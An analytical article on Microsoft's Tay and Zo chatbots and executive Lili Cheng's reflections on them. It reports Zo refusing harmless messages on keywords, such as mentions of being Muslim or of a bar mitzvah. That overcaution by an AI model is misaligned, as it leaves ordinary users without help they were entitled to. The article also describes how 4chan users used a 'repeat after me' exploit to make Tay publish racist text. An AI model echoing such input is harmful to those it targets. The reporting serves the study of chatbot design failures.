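# Lili Cheng on Microsoft's Tay and Zo chatbots

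## What Tay and Zo were, and Cheng's part in them

Lili Cheng is a Microsoft executive and researcher who ran FUSE Labs (Future Social Experiences Labs), the group where the company developed Tay. Tay was an experimental English-language social chatbot, designed for open-ended conversation rather than tasks such as booking a flight. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it posted racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. Its successor, Zo, appeared later that year with tighter limits on what it would discuss, and ran until 2019.

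Cheng has since talked and written about what Microsoft learned from Tay. How much we can learn from those remarks depends partly on how closely she was involved with each chatbot. The evidence of her involvement is good for Tay but poor for Zo.

### Cheng's career

Cheng is a registered architect who worked on urban design and large buildings in Tokyo and Los Angeles before moving into software, according to her official biography, Microsoft's *Lili Cheng*. She joined Apple in 1993 and Microsoft in 1995, according to Women of IxD's *Lili Cheng*. At Apple she worked on QuickTime Conferencing and QuickTime VR. At Microsoft she joined the Virtual Worlds research group and worked on two early online chat programs, V-Chat and Comic Chat, the second of which drew the conversation as a comic strip. By the time of Tay, she had been designing software around conversation for some twenty years.

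In 2001 she started Microsoft's Social Computing Group, and from 2004 to 2006 she directed user experience for Windows during Vista's development. She ran FUSE Labs from 2009 to 2016, including when Tay ran. NYU Tisch's *Lili Cheng* lists her as the lab's distinguished engineer and general manager, while an April 2016 Fast Co.Design profile, which Microsoft excerpted on its news site, calls her director of the lab "where Tay was developed".

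Cheng later became a corporate vice president, probably in 2017. Cordova (2024), in *AI Industry Accelerators*, gives that date but also says she joined Microsoft in 2006, eleven years after she actually did. Women of IxD also gives her that rank as of 2017, which supports the date. She went on to be chief technology officer of the company's business applications group and now heads Microsoft Research Americas, which includes the laboratories in Redmond, New England, New York and Montreal.

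### Why Microsoft expected Tay to work

Microsoft already had a very popular social chatbot, Xiaoice, which had the persona of a 17-year-old girl and had been talking to people in China since 2014. Yongdong Wang, whose East Asian group at Microsoft was responsible for Xiaoice, reported in Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016) that it had had more than 10 billion conversations, most of them about private matters. Wang measured quality by the average number of turns, or exchanges between the two parties, in a conversation. Xiaoice averaged 23, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for ordinary digital assistants.

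Wang also explained roughly how the program worked. It sat on top of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Because most conversations resemble one that somebody has already had, it looked for a similar exchange and ranked the candidate replies. By January 2016, 26 percent of the data in its core chat software came from its own conversations with people. Wang presented this reuse of what users typed as a strength.

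Two weeks before Tay's launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, still described Xiaoice as a research project. Vanian (2016), in *How a Microsoft Research Project Captured the Hearts of Millions*, reported that Xiaoice had 40 million followers on the Chinese social network Weibo and that Lee thought its technology was not yet ready for Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant.

Xiaoice's success could not show how such a program would fare on an American social network. After Tay's failure, Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, argued that Xiaoice had learned its language from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have stopped anyone who tried to corrupt the chatbot. This explanation seems plausible, though it comes from a reporter and not from Microsoft. It also has limits, because Xiaoice did meet abuse. A Chinese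 journalist who interviewed it in July 2014 asked why it never got angry at the many people who insulted it.

### What Microsoft released

Tay's official purpose was to "experiment with and conduct research on conversational understanding". CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* reported at the time that Microsoft aimed it at young adults because they were the main users of mobile chat services. The company gave it the slang of an 18- to 24-year-old and put it on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Tay replied to people's messages and captioned their photographs, and on Twitter anyone could see the results.

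Microsoft disclosed little about how it had built Tay. According to the launch page, Microsoft built it using "relevant public data" and material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. The company described the data as anonymized and "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", and said it might keep anonymized conversations for up to a year. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) noted on launch day that the company did not name the AI techniques involved. Microsoft promised more detail at its developer conference the following week, but by then Tay was offline.

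### How Tay failed

The conversations were harmless for the first few hours. Then somebody on 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to Tay's account and urged readers to flood the chatbot with racist, misogynist and antisemitic language, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019).

The easiest way to do damage was to tell Tay to repeat a phrase, which it then published as its own words. This "repeat after me" exploit required no skill or machine learning. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found, from a search of Tay's output, that many of the nastiest tweets came about this way.

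But some of Tay's replies did not repeat what users had told it to say. When a user asked in the middle of an ordinary conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When users sent it the former name of Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, it praised her in one reply and insulted her in another. Within 15 hours, Tay had both called feminism a "cancer" and declared its love for feminism. Some of Tay's material was vile, and Tay seems to have produced whatever that material made likely for a given prompt rather than come to hold extremist opinions.

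Developers usually stop chatbots from repeating words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", but Spokane Public Radio (2016) reported that Tay apparently had no such block.

Microsoft's staff spent hours deleting Tay's tweets and may also have tried to correct it by hand while it was running. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) describes how, after users pushed Tay to endorse Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in video games, it began answering questions on the subject with one of a few nearly identical condemnations. If that was a manual fix, it could have covered only a small part of the problem. Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours, or roughly 100 a minute, far more than a team could have read before they went out.

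Shortly after midnight, Tay posted a message about needing sleep and went silent. In its first public explanation, on 24 March, Microsoft said that Tay was a machine learning project, that some of its responses were "inappropriate", and that the company was making adjustments.

Six days later, Tay came back online by mistake. On 30 March the account sent the same message, "You are too fast, please take a rest", to hundreds of users, and also posted about smoking marijuana in front of the police. Microsoft said staff had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing, as quoted in The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016). The episode lasted about 15 minutes, according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft's Tay AI chatbot wakes up, starts tweeting like crazy*, and ended with the account set to private. The tweets were milder than those of the week before,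 but Microsoft had lost control of the account for the second time in eight days, just after promising to take more care.

### What outsiders do not know about how Tay learned

Microsoft never published a technical description of Tay, so it is uncertain whether all of the usual account, that Twitter users taught it to be racist, is correct.

Microsoft promoted Tay as getting smarter the more people chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". This could mean that Tay kept a profile of each user and adjusted its replies to that person, which the launch page described. It could also mean that Tay updated a shared model, so that what one user typed could later appear in a reply to a stranger. A group of trolls could corrupt Tay for everybody else only if it learned in the second way.

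Many later writers assume the second reading is correct. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) states that every new conversation went into a database and that the model retrained itself on it. The paper cites an academic article for this, not Microsoft.

The machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity, writing as Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, took nearly the opposite view: Tay may not have learned anything after launch. Smerity traced one reply that people had admired for its wit to an identical tweet from a month earlier, and argued that many of the most notorious replies were likewise near-copies of old material. On this account the poison was in the training data from the start. Copying of that sort is also what one would expect from a system that looked up past exchanges, as Xiaoice did, although nobody outside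 Microsoft has shown that Tay worked in the same way. (Smerity's own guess was a neural network that had memorized its data.)

The closest thing to inside evidence came two years later, in Fortune's *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (2018). According to the article, Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft research executive, had asked the company's language specialists to find out what went wrong, and they concluded that the developers had overlooked basic good practice for chatbots. The article adds that nothing limited the kind of data Tay would "absorb and build on". That favours live learning, but the wording is the magazine's, not the engineers', and the article doesn't explain how or how fast Tay absorbed data. The Gervais reply is consistent with either explanation. Repeat-after-me is the only mechanism of the failure that outsiders can describe with confidence.

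### Peter Lee's apology

Microsoft's fullest statement was *Learning from Tay's introduction*, published on 25 March 2016 by Peter Lee, then corporate vice president at Microsoft Research. Lee wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" for the tweets and that they did not represent Microsoft or how it had designed Tay.

Lee then defended the team's preparation, saying it had put in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the chatbot under various conditions. Once the developers were comfortable with its behavior, they wanted a bigger audience, and Twitter was the logical place to find one. There, in Lee's account, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". The team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The post, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Trust* quotes at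 length, accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing this possibility.

Lee did not explain what the oversight was, as both Vanian and The Washington Post pointed out. If it was the repeat-after-me feature, "attack" is a rather strong word for something any user could do by typing three words. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, doubted that there had been much coordination, because people need no organizing to post outrageous things at a chatbot. The 4chan post suggests there was some. But an open invitation on a message board is a predictable hazard of the public internet, and a defence against one user misusing the chatbot would also have been a fair defence against many.

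The claims about testing are harder to judge. Lee wrote that the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", while Horvitz told Fortune in 2018 that "we didn't plan for how it was going to perform in the open world". Both statements could be true, because a team can test hard for a positive experience without asking what hostile strangers would do with the program.

Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Rivas and colleagues noted in 2020 that Tay had not returned.

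### Who built Tay, and who ran Zo

Tay's launch page credited Microsoft's Technology and Research group and its Bing team. According to the Fast Co.Design profile, Tay was developed in FUSE Labs. These accounts are compatible, since FUSE Labs was a research group, but they don't show who did what, and in particular who decided that Tay was ready for Twitter. Cheng was clearly responsible for the lab, but her personal part in the design choices that failed is unclear.

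Her official biography lists "agents including Xiaoice and Tay" among the projects of an effort that began in Microsoft Research in 2015. Xiaoice had come out the year before and belonged to Wang's group, so a project's inclusion shows that Cheng was involved in some way, but not necessarily that she controlled it.

Zo is missing from that list. When Microsoft (2016) introduced Zo, Harry Shum, head of its Artificial Intelligence and Research group, spoke for the company. According to the announcement, Zo was built on the software behind Xiaoice and Rinna, a Japanese counterpart. Cheng's time at FUSE Labs ended that year. By 2017 she was a corporate vice president in AI and research, so she may well have had some say over Zo, but that is a guess from the organization chart, and there is no direct evidence that she ran it.

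The main dates in Zo's life are these:

- **October 2016:** Microsoft quietly released Zo in the United States on Kik, according to the company announcement carried in TechVorm's *Microsoft Announces Progress Made in Artificial Intelligence*. The December date that most accounts give is that of the official introduction.
- **5 December 2016:** The press noticed. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot*, reported that Microsoft was testing Zo on Kik.
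- **13 December 2016:** Microsoft introduced Zo officially. It claimed 115,000 users by then, a figure that TechSpective (2016) repeated. An invitation-only preview opened on Facebook, Twitter and Snapchat, as described in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's Zo chatbot launches on Facebook, Twitter and Snapchat*, and Microsoft planned versions for Skype and Facebook Messenger.
- **2019:** Microsoft retired Zo.

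## What Cheng said about Tay in interviews and talks

Cheng made her clearest public statement about Tay in an interview with Ina Fried. The technology site Recode published it on 6 April 2016, two weeks after Tay failed, under the title *The Human Looking to Put More Humanity into Microsoft's Bots*, and it is now on Vox. In the passage that Women of IxD quotes, Cheng said that the lesson of Tay "isn't that bots are bad" but that "the humans who use them" need more thought. She added that much of this came down to "human conversation and what works, social norms".

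Cheng discussed Tay in several other interviews and talks. Most of these are recordings, though, and the organizers' descriptions are only a few lines long.

### Other remarks in print

At the end of 2015, when Microsoft researchers gave their forecasts for the coming year, Cheng predicted that artificial intelligence would "help us laugh and be more productive". The Federalist's *The Rise of the Sex Crazed Twitter Nazi Bots* (2016), an opinion piece that misspelled her name as Chang, joked that she had been right about the laughing. Her forecast fits what Microsoft was building. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that a Microsoft researcher who worked on Tay called it "really designed to be entertainment", and that people on the project said it had "positions on things".

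John Brownlee profiled Cheng for Fast Co.Design in April 2016. The profile opens with Cheng waking up to find that Tay had gone wrong, days before Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was due to present conversation as the company's new focus. Microsoft put this opening on its news site. Cheng told Brownlee that her projects over twenty years had "all tended to be social, interactive, high risk, and ambiguous". She was talking about her whole career, and Brownlee added that this described Tay.

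Brownlee also reported that Tay had described a selfie of Cheng, then 51, as the "cougar in the room". Reporters who tried Tay in its first hours also noticed that it could be rude without being racist.

In June, Cheng helped organize Botness, a two-day meeting of bot makers in San Francisco. She told The Verge for *Why Microsoft is betting its future on AI* that she wanted to know which "problems and challenges" they could work on together. She was talking about making bots compatible with one another. The reporter, not Cheng, called Tay a "fiasco" in that article. Later in 2016, VentureBeat interviewed her for *How Microsoft plans to find you the best bots*, and the interview covered whether Tay would ever return.

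### Talks and podcasts

Cheng gave two talks and two podcast interviews between 2016 and April 2017 that bear on Tay or on its Chinese model, Xiaoice:

- **Keynote at the O'Reilly Artificial Intelligence Conference, New York, 2016.** There is a video. O'Reilly's *Humanizing AI development* gives the subject as the human aspects of artificial intelligence, and the full title promises lessons from China and Xiaoice.
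- **O'Reilly Bots Podcast, 29 September 2016.** The recording, posted as O'Reilly's *Lili Cheng on bot personalities* (2016), lasts 56 minutes. One of the two hosts, Bruner (2016), in *Lili Cheng on bot personalities*, listed the topics, which included the design of good dialogue, Microsoft's aim of making conversations playful, and the "fate and significance" of Tay.
- **"Bots in Society", O'Reilly Bot Day, San Francisco, 19 October 2016.** A summary is in Microsoft's *O'Reilly Bot Day 2016* (2016).
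- **Financial Times podcast with Richard Waters, 5 April 2017.** The recording lasts 32 minutes. The description of Financial Times' *Engineering your own chatbot* (2017) lists what Microsoft learned from Tay among the subjects. It does not mention Zo, which Microsoft had officially introduced the previous December.

The Bot Day summary has the most detail. According to Microsoft, Cheng drew on Xiaoice and on Tay, "whose learning capabilities were corrupted by trolls", to reflect on how people were embracing bots. The phrase about trolls may be the event organizers' rather than hers. Whoever wrote it believed Tay had learned from its users after launch, which Smerity doubted. However, an event listing is weak evidence on a technical question.

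Cheng seems to have said little in public about Tay since the Financial Times podcast. In a 2018 interview with the software company Intercom, she mentioned neither Tay nor Zo. At an event held by the chipmaker Micron the same year, she said that people "aren't binary" and "they're messy", which is close to what she told Recode about Tay. Micron's *Conversational AI* (2019) presents this as the reason realistic conversational software is hard to build, and cites Xiaoice, by then credited with more than 650 million users, as Microsoft's success.

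### The argument behind Cheng's lesson

The advice to think harder about "the humans who use them" is better read as a point about testing than as a polite way of blaming the public. A program that books flights has a narrow job, so its makers can list most of what customers will ask, but nobody can write such a list for a social chatbot. Its replies depend on what people type, which depends on who they are, who is watching and what they think the program is for. Engineers who test only the code therefore don't know how the chatbot will behave, and need to study conversation as seriously as software.

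The history of chatbots gives this argument some support. Neff and Nagy describe two early programs that worked in similar ways but played opposite roles. Eliza, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist who answers everything with another question, so its failures to understand looked like part of the therapist's method. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby made Parry imitate a paranoid person, so users expected it to be hostile and to misread them. Both designers picked roles in which the program's mistakes made sense.

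Tay's role gave it no such protection. It played a cheeky young person with opinions, and people will naturally ask someone like that about Hitler or feminism. On Twitter, even a garbled answer looked like an opinion.

The contrast between Tay and Xiaoice is a second piece of support, though weaker than it looks. Neff and Nagy treat the two as functionally similar code that produced very different results in two countries, which would mean that the users and the setting made most of the difference. But Tay's design is unpublished, so the similarity is partly an assumption. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*, like Vanian, also points to Chinese censorship as another explanation.

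Studying conversation can lead writers to replies that an engineer with a list of banned words would not find. Deborah Harrison, the first writer of dialogue for Microsoft's assistant Cortana, gave an example in Georgian's *Getting Conversational AI Right at Microsoft* (2021). Some users told Cortana that it was fat. Denying it or complaining of rudeness would have conceded that the word was an insult, which Harrison's team did not accept. After weeks of work, the writers had a few answers, including a joke about Cortana being comfortable with its curve (its symbol is a circle).

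But Harrison's writers composed Cortana's answer in advance. Nobody wrote or checked most of Tay's tweets before they went out, so knowing a lot about conversation would have helped only if somebody had used that knowledge to limit what the software could produce.

The lesson is also hard to apply to Tay in particular, because Microsoft had already given some thought to conversation. It had hired improvisational comedians and run user studies with diverse groups. Tay's makers seem to have studied how to make a conversation fun for people who wanted one. They paid much less attention to people who wanted to wreck it, and Cheng doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of study in her two sentences.

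### The case that the abuse was foreseeable

Other designers and writers made this complaint within a day of the launch. Zoë Quinn, a video game designer and a target of the Gamergate harassment campaign, was among the people Tay insulted. Quinn wrote on Twitter that designers who were not asking "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed. Ingram (2016) quoted this in Fortune, along with a tweet from Jeremy Merrill, who wondered whether Microsoft had thought about the problem at all or talked to anyone. Cheng did bring bot makers together at Botness three months later. The public radio report on WBOI (2016) drew the simplest lesson, that anything on the internet will attract trolls.

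Warnings about how people treat chatbots were in print before the Tay disaster. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 paper by De Angeli, Johnson and Coventry, who found that people talking to computer agents tended to dominate them, be rude to them and assume they were stupid. The three researchers predicted that social agents would have a hard time with "such unfriendly partners". Another study, by Hill, Randolph Ford and Farreras in 2015, found that people regularly used swear words and sexual words with chatbots. Many users had also insulted Microsoft's own chatbot Xiaoice, and Twitter's problem with harassment was well known.

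The critics are right that somebody at Microsoft should have foreseen, without the benefit of hindsight, that users would feed Tay things to repeat. Peter Lee said in his apology that the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse and missed one, which would be a reasonable excuse if the attack had been obscure. But according to Ingram, chatbots had long repeated users' statements back to them, including SmarterChild, a popular program of the instant-messaging era.

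Some critics objected to the idea that users had corrupted a sound product. Sinders, whom Neff and Nagy quote, argued that if people can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw" and "that's on you". Sinders also called it a large oversight to release a bot that talked to people on Twitter, given the site's history of harassment, especially of women. The technology writer Chiel reported that users of 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, had shared methods for getting Tay to repeat racist statements. Chiel still held Microsoft partly to blame for putting an "easily-abused" bot on Twitter.

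Mauro (2017), in *Chatbot Based Content Discovery*, called Tay a "disciplinary failure", meaning that a leading company had built something for a complicated social setting without examining that setting critically. He saw the trolls as, in effect, critics, because they exposed the basic error of letting Tay learn from what users typed with no editorial control. If the offensive material was already in the training data, as Smerity argued, Microsoft has even less excuse, since it chose that data.

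Santa Clara University took a position between the two camps. It reported that experienced chatbot designers outside Microsoft saw "clear failures" to anticipate the attack, but it also complained that many news stories had ignored the people who attacked Tay on purpose. These criticisms are compatible, since Microsoft could have been careless and the attackers still to blame.

### How Twitter users explained Tay

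Gina Neff, then at Oxford, and Peter Nagy, at Arizona State University, studied how ordinary Twitter users saw Tay. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's behavior or personality, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016 under the hashtags #taytweets, #tayandyou and #tay. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, wrote down their impressions, and then compared notes to look for blind spots. They describe the method as phenomenological, meaning that its purpose is to record how people experienced something, not to explain what caused it.

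Neff and Nagy found two broad reactions. Some users saw Tay as a victim, a naive program that humanity, Twitter or the millennial generation had ruined, and thought its tweets reflected society. One user remarked that it takes a village to raise a child, but that if the village is Twitter, the child turns out "a vulgar, racist, junkie troll". Others saw Tay as a threat, compared it to the Terminator films or to Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics, and took it as a sign that technology was escaping human control.

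Neff and Nagy found neither reaction satisfactory, since one blames only bad people and the other only runaway machines. They proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for what happens when people act through a technology that also shapes what they can do. On this view, Tay's tweets resulted from its designers' choices, its software and its users together. Users' ideas about Tay also mattered. Many thought it showed objectively what people really think, which its designers had not intended and no chatbot could do.

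The study documents both reactions but can't establish which was more common. Neff and Nagy don't report how many of the 1,000 tweets fell under each theme, and the sample probably favors jokes and big statements because people who use a hashtag are addressing an audience. Most of the two-week window also fell after Tay had gone offline, when many users would have been responding to news coverage.

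The study still gives Cheng some support. The designers meant Tay to be a fun toy for young people, but many users treated it as a mirror or a monster. A team that had studied what people imagine chatbots to be might have noticed this difference before launch.

The critics Quinn, Sinders and Chiel said that Microsoft had designed Tay badly, but neither theme includes this complaint. Users blamed the public in the victim tweets and the technology in the threat tweets. One user asked why Microsoft should apologize at all. At least in this sample, it seems that mainly professionals thought the company had simply been careless with a product.

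"Symbiotic agency" is less useful for deciding who should have done what. Neff and Nagy ask whether to blame Tay, its coders, Twitter users, the pranksters or Microsoft's executives, and essentially answer that the action was shared. That may well describe what happened, but of these parties, only Microsoft could have tested Tay against hostile users before the launch.

### Where Cheng and the critics differ

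Cheng and the critics gave much of the same advice. She wanted more thought about the people who use bots, and Quinn wanted designers to ask how someone could use a bot to do harm. Mauro's complaint that Microsoft ignored a complex social environment is similar to Cheng's remark about social norms. Lee made a similar point in his apology, quoted in Business Insider's *Microsoft says it faces 'difficult' challenges in AI design*, when he wrote that the challenges are "just as much social as they are technical".

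Cheng's wording about responsibility is softer than Sinders's, but the difference looks like one of tone. Sinders said bluntly who should have given the matter more thought. Cheng did not say, though she can hardly have meant anyone except Tay's makers. Nadella later put it much as the critics had, saying "As designers of AI, it's our responsibility," according to ITPro's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*.

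A more important difference is that Cheng spoke about the people who use bots, while Quinn worried about the people bots are used against. A design team can learn a lot about what makes a conversation pleasant for the user without ever considering the people the bot insults.

Cheng and Lee probably also disagree with the critics about how much anyone can know before a launch. Lee wrote that Microsoft could not predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", and Cheng's description of her projects as high risk suggests a similar attitude. The critics thought nobody needed a public failure to learn what trolls do. The critics were right about Tay, but Lee's general point also has some merit.

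When Microsoft launched a later project called personality chat, Harrison's team hired outside staff to monitor it around the clock, partly because they expected an organized attack from 4chan. No attack had come by the time of Harrison's interview with Georgian. But the monitors found questions the writers hadn't anticipated, and replies that were "catastrophically offensive" because the software had misunderstood the user. The team fixed the worst of these right away. It seems designers can foresee some abuse but not all of it, which is a reason to release a chatbot only when people are ready to monitor and correct it.

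The most basic disagreement is over whether chatbots should seem human at all. In *What does it mean to build bots ethically?*, Rosenberg (2016) quoted the bot maker Darius Kazemi, who tries to make his own bots "as inhuman and alien as possible". Kazemi takes responsibility for whatever they say, but thinks an ugly remark from a simple, obviously mechanical bot hurts less than the same remark from one that seems like a person. Microsoft had given Tay an age, slang and opinions, and Cheng kept trying to make bots more human after Tay failed. If Kazemi is right, understanding human conversation better has a drawback that Cheng's lesson leaves out, because a more convincing chatbot's worst replies will hurt more.

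## What Zo refused to discuss, and how well that worked

Microsoft limited who could talk to Zo and who could see its replies, and it made the chatbot back out of conversations about politics, religion and race. The company never published its rules, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from reporters who messaged Zo and published its replies.

### A smaller audience

In December 2016, people had to apply to use Zo. According to Wired UK's *Microsoft chatbot Zo is a censored version of Tay* (2016), the sign-up page asked for a Kik username and a Twitter handle, and had a checkbox for people who used Facebook Messenger or Snapchat instead.

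Tay had also been on Kik, so the bigger change was the move away from public tweets. If Zo wrote something vile on Kik, only one person saw it unless they shared a screenshot. This made the repeat-after-me exploit much less fun, because a user who got Zo to repeat a slur in private would only be reading their own words back.

A smaller audience could spare Microsoft some embarrassment, but it couldn't improve Zo's replies. When Zo got into trouble in 2017, Shah wrote in *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* that Microsoft had kept it on Kik because Tay had failed publicly on Twitter. That is a sensible guess at the motive, but Microsoft had opened a preview on Facebook months earlier. The audience also grew. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* reports that by 2018 Zo was on Messenger, Kik, Skype, Twitter and GroupMe, but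 doesn't say whether it posted publicly on Twitter.

### Stock answers to political questions

Dina Bass tried Zo on Kik in December 2016 for the Bloomberg article *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*. When she asked whether Donald Trump, then president-elect, was racist, Zo replied that "that kinda language is just not a good look". When she asked whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, it replied that "politics is something you're not supposed to casually discuss".

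Both questions invited Zo to insult a politician, and Zo answered neither. But it objected to Bass's language in the first and to her subject in the second. Perhaps the word "racist" triggered one rule and Clinton's name another.

Other tests suggest Microsoft's staff had written these replies in advance. VentureBeat asked about the merits of abortion and got the same sentence Bass got about Clinton. The website MSPoweruser asked about Trump and, as Vanian reported, Zo answered, "People can say some awful things when talking politics so I don't discuss." Seven months later another reporter typed only "Sarah palin" and got that line again, according to Neowin. Zo seems to have detected a forbidden subject and picked a stock reply, whatever the user had asked.

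Zo could end the conversation if the user persisted. When VentureBeat kept asking about Nazis and the alt-right, Zo objected to each question and said "Bye!" after the third. It was gentler with Bloomberg. After Zo refused four times, Bass asked what it wanted to talk about, and it proposed the question of who invented the first pickle.

Zo's restrictions on political topics were broad from the start. It wouldn't tell VentureBeat how many elected representatives there are in Congress. When a reporter for the news service IDG merely mentioned Trump's conversation with the leader of Taiwan, Zo said it wasn't interested in discussing politics, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft’s new Zo chatbot dodges politics, doesn’t always make sense* (2016).

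Tay apparently had no word filter and tended to answer when users asked for opinions. These topic restrictions dealt with both weaknesses by having Zo give a stock refusal instead of an opinion.

Zo also lacked Tay's ability to caption pictures, which Tay had used to put the word "swag" on pictures of Hitler's face. When Bass sent Zo a short clip of Hitler, Zo replied that it couldn't read that type of file yet. The "yet" suggests that Microsoft hadn't left the ability out as a precaution.

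It is less clear what Microsoft did about Zo learning from users. Microsoft's announcement of Zo said that the chatbot "learns from human interactions". If trolls did corrupt Tay by talking to it, users could corrupt a private chatbot that learns from them in the same way, only more slowly. A spokesperson later told Quartz that the Zo team reviewed users' concerns and added new abilities methodically. That may mean people checked what Zo learned before it went into use, but the spokesperson didn't say so.

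### Opinions that got through

In July 2017, Alex Kantrowitz of BuzzFeed News showed that Zo could still give opinions on subjects Microsoft had programmed it to avoid. After Zo deflected a message about Sarah Palin, Kantrowitz asked what it thought about healthcare. Zo replied, in only its fourth message of the conversation, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent." When he sent only Osama bin Laden's name, Zo credited bin Laden's "capture" to years of intelligence gathering under more than one administration.

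The bin Laden remark is bland and wrong, since American forces killed him. The remark about the Qur'an is much worse. It reads like half of somebody's argument about Islam. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had drawn Zo's personality from publicly available conversations and some private chats, so the sentence may well have come from one of those and been attached to the wrong question. The misspelling might also matter, because a filter that checked Zo's replies for "Quran" or "Koran" would have missed "quaran". Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether that is what happened.

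Microsoft said that it had taken action to eliminate such behavior, that these responses were rare, and that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. It was pretty happy with Zo's progress and planned to keep it running. It said it objected to the answers because they wouldn't encourage someone to keep talking to Zo.

This last explanation is odd, because a Muslim teenager who read that the Qur'an is very violent would have a more serious reason to object than boredom. If the aim was to keep people talking, many of Zo's refusals also failed.

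### Harmless messages that Zo refused

Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin argued against those refusals in the 2018 Quartz article, after talking to Zo from time to time for more than a year. In her best test, she sent two nearly identical messages. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo answered, "ugh, i hate that that's happening to you. what happened?" When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion, or told her "for the last time" to stop talking politics. Both messages warranted the same sympathy, so the mention of being Muslim must have changed Zo's response.

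Zo also treated mentions of Jewish and Christian life differently, which is harder to excuse. When Stuart-Ulin told Zo that a song it had sent her "played at my bar mitzvah", it brushed her off. But when she wrote "We have church on Sunday", it replied, "sure, but I have to go to work after." An even-handed rule against religion would have blocked both messages. Stuart-Ulin noticed that nearly all the blocked subjects matched the trolling that had worked on Tay. Trolls had used Tay to attack Jews, which is probably why words connected with Jews were treated as risky and "church" was not.

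Zo also used to react badly to mentions of Iraq and Iran, even in a greeting. Shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft for comment, Zo became a little milder about some terms. It tried to change the subject in response to "Jews" or "Arabs", but still eventually left the conversation. Microsoft declined to explain the reaction to "bar mitzvah" or to say whether Zo would ever be able to discuss such topics.

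### Why one filter makes both mistakes

*Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) explains how the usual tool, a blacklist, works. (O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research, but the paper discusses Zo from the outside.) A developer writes a list of forbidden strings of letters, and the program checks each message against it. In one public example, a Twitter bot discards a draft tweet if any part of it matches the list. A chatbot can also check the user's messages and respond to a match with a warning.

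Such a program only compares letters, so it can't take into account what the speaker means. In Stuart-Ulin's example, "We're all Jews here" is a friendly remark, while "They're all Jews here" may well be antisemitic. A rule that reacts to the word "Jews" has to refuse both or allow both, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

Adding words to the list lets fewer offensive messages through but blocks more harmless ones. No list of subjects will catch a message like the question about healthcare, which contained nothing to suggest that a remark about Islam would follow.

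Microsoft told Quartz that it used machine learning, "semantic models", rules and human intervention, so Zo's filter was probably more than a list of banned words. "Bar mitzvah" could have been on such a list, or a model could have placed it close to "Jews" in meaning. Still, the paired messages suggest that single words often determined whether Zo refused.

### The argument over blunt refusal

The best reason for refusing bluntly is that letting offensive content through does more harm than refusing a harmless message. Tay's tweets made news around the world and forced Microsoft to apologize, while a needless refusal annoys one person. Darius Kazemi, who wrote the public blacklist that Schlesinger and colleagues describe, is willing to block words like "homogenous" and "Pakistan" to avoid missing slurs that contain some of the same letters.

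But Kazemi's tool screens what a bot is about to tweet, so if it discards a harmless draft about Pakistan, no reader knows. Zo refused people who had just written to it, sometimes about something painful, and they could see exactly which word had triggered the refusal. Blocking harmless messages to avoid offensive ones is therefore a much worse trade-off for a chatbot that holds conversations. Schlesinger and colleagues object to it even on Twitter, because blocking "Pakistan" makes a whole country and its diaspora invisible.

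A second argument for refusal is that Zo handled these subjects badly. In September 2017 Schlesinger and colleagues told it about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked what it thought. Zo answered "Choctaw", the name of an unrelated Native American people. They found this disrespectful because it treated indigenous nations as interchangeable. A program that answers a question about music this way would probably also do badly with one about the Holocaust. However, the exchange also counts against relying on a filter, since Zo's reply contained no forbidden words.

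Stuart-Ulin's strongest objection is that the rules shut out people who weren't trolls. She points out that Islam is the religion of some 1.8 billion people as well as a target for trolls, and that Zo's young users were far more likely than trolls to mention a bar mitzvah. She also compares Zo with Google's response in 2015, when its photo software labeled black people as gorillas. Google blocked the label, along with "monkey" and "chimp", instead of fixing the data. Both companies hid the error without improving the software.

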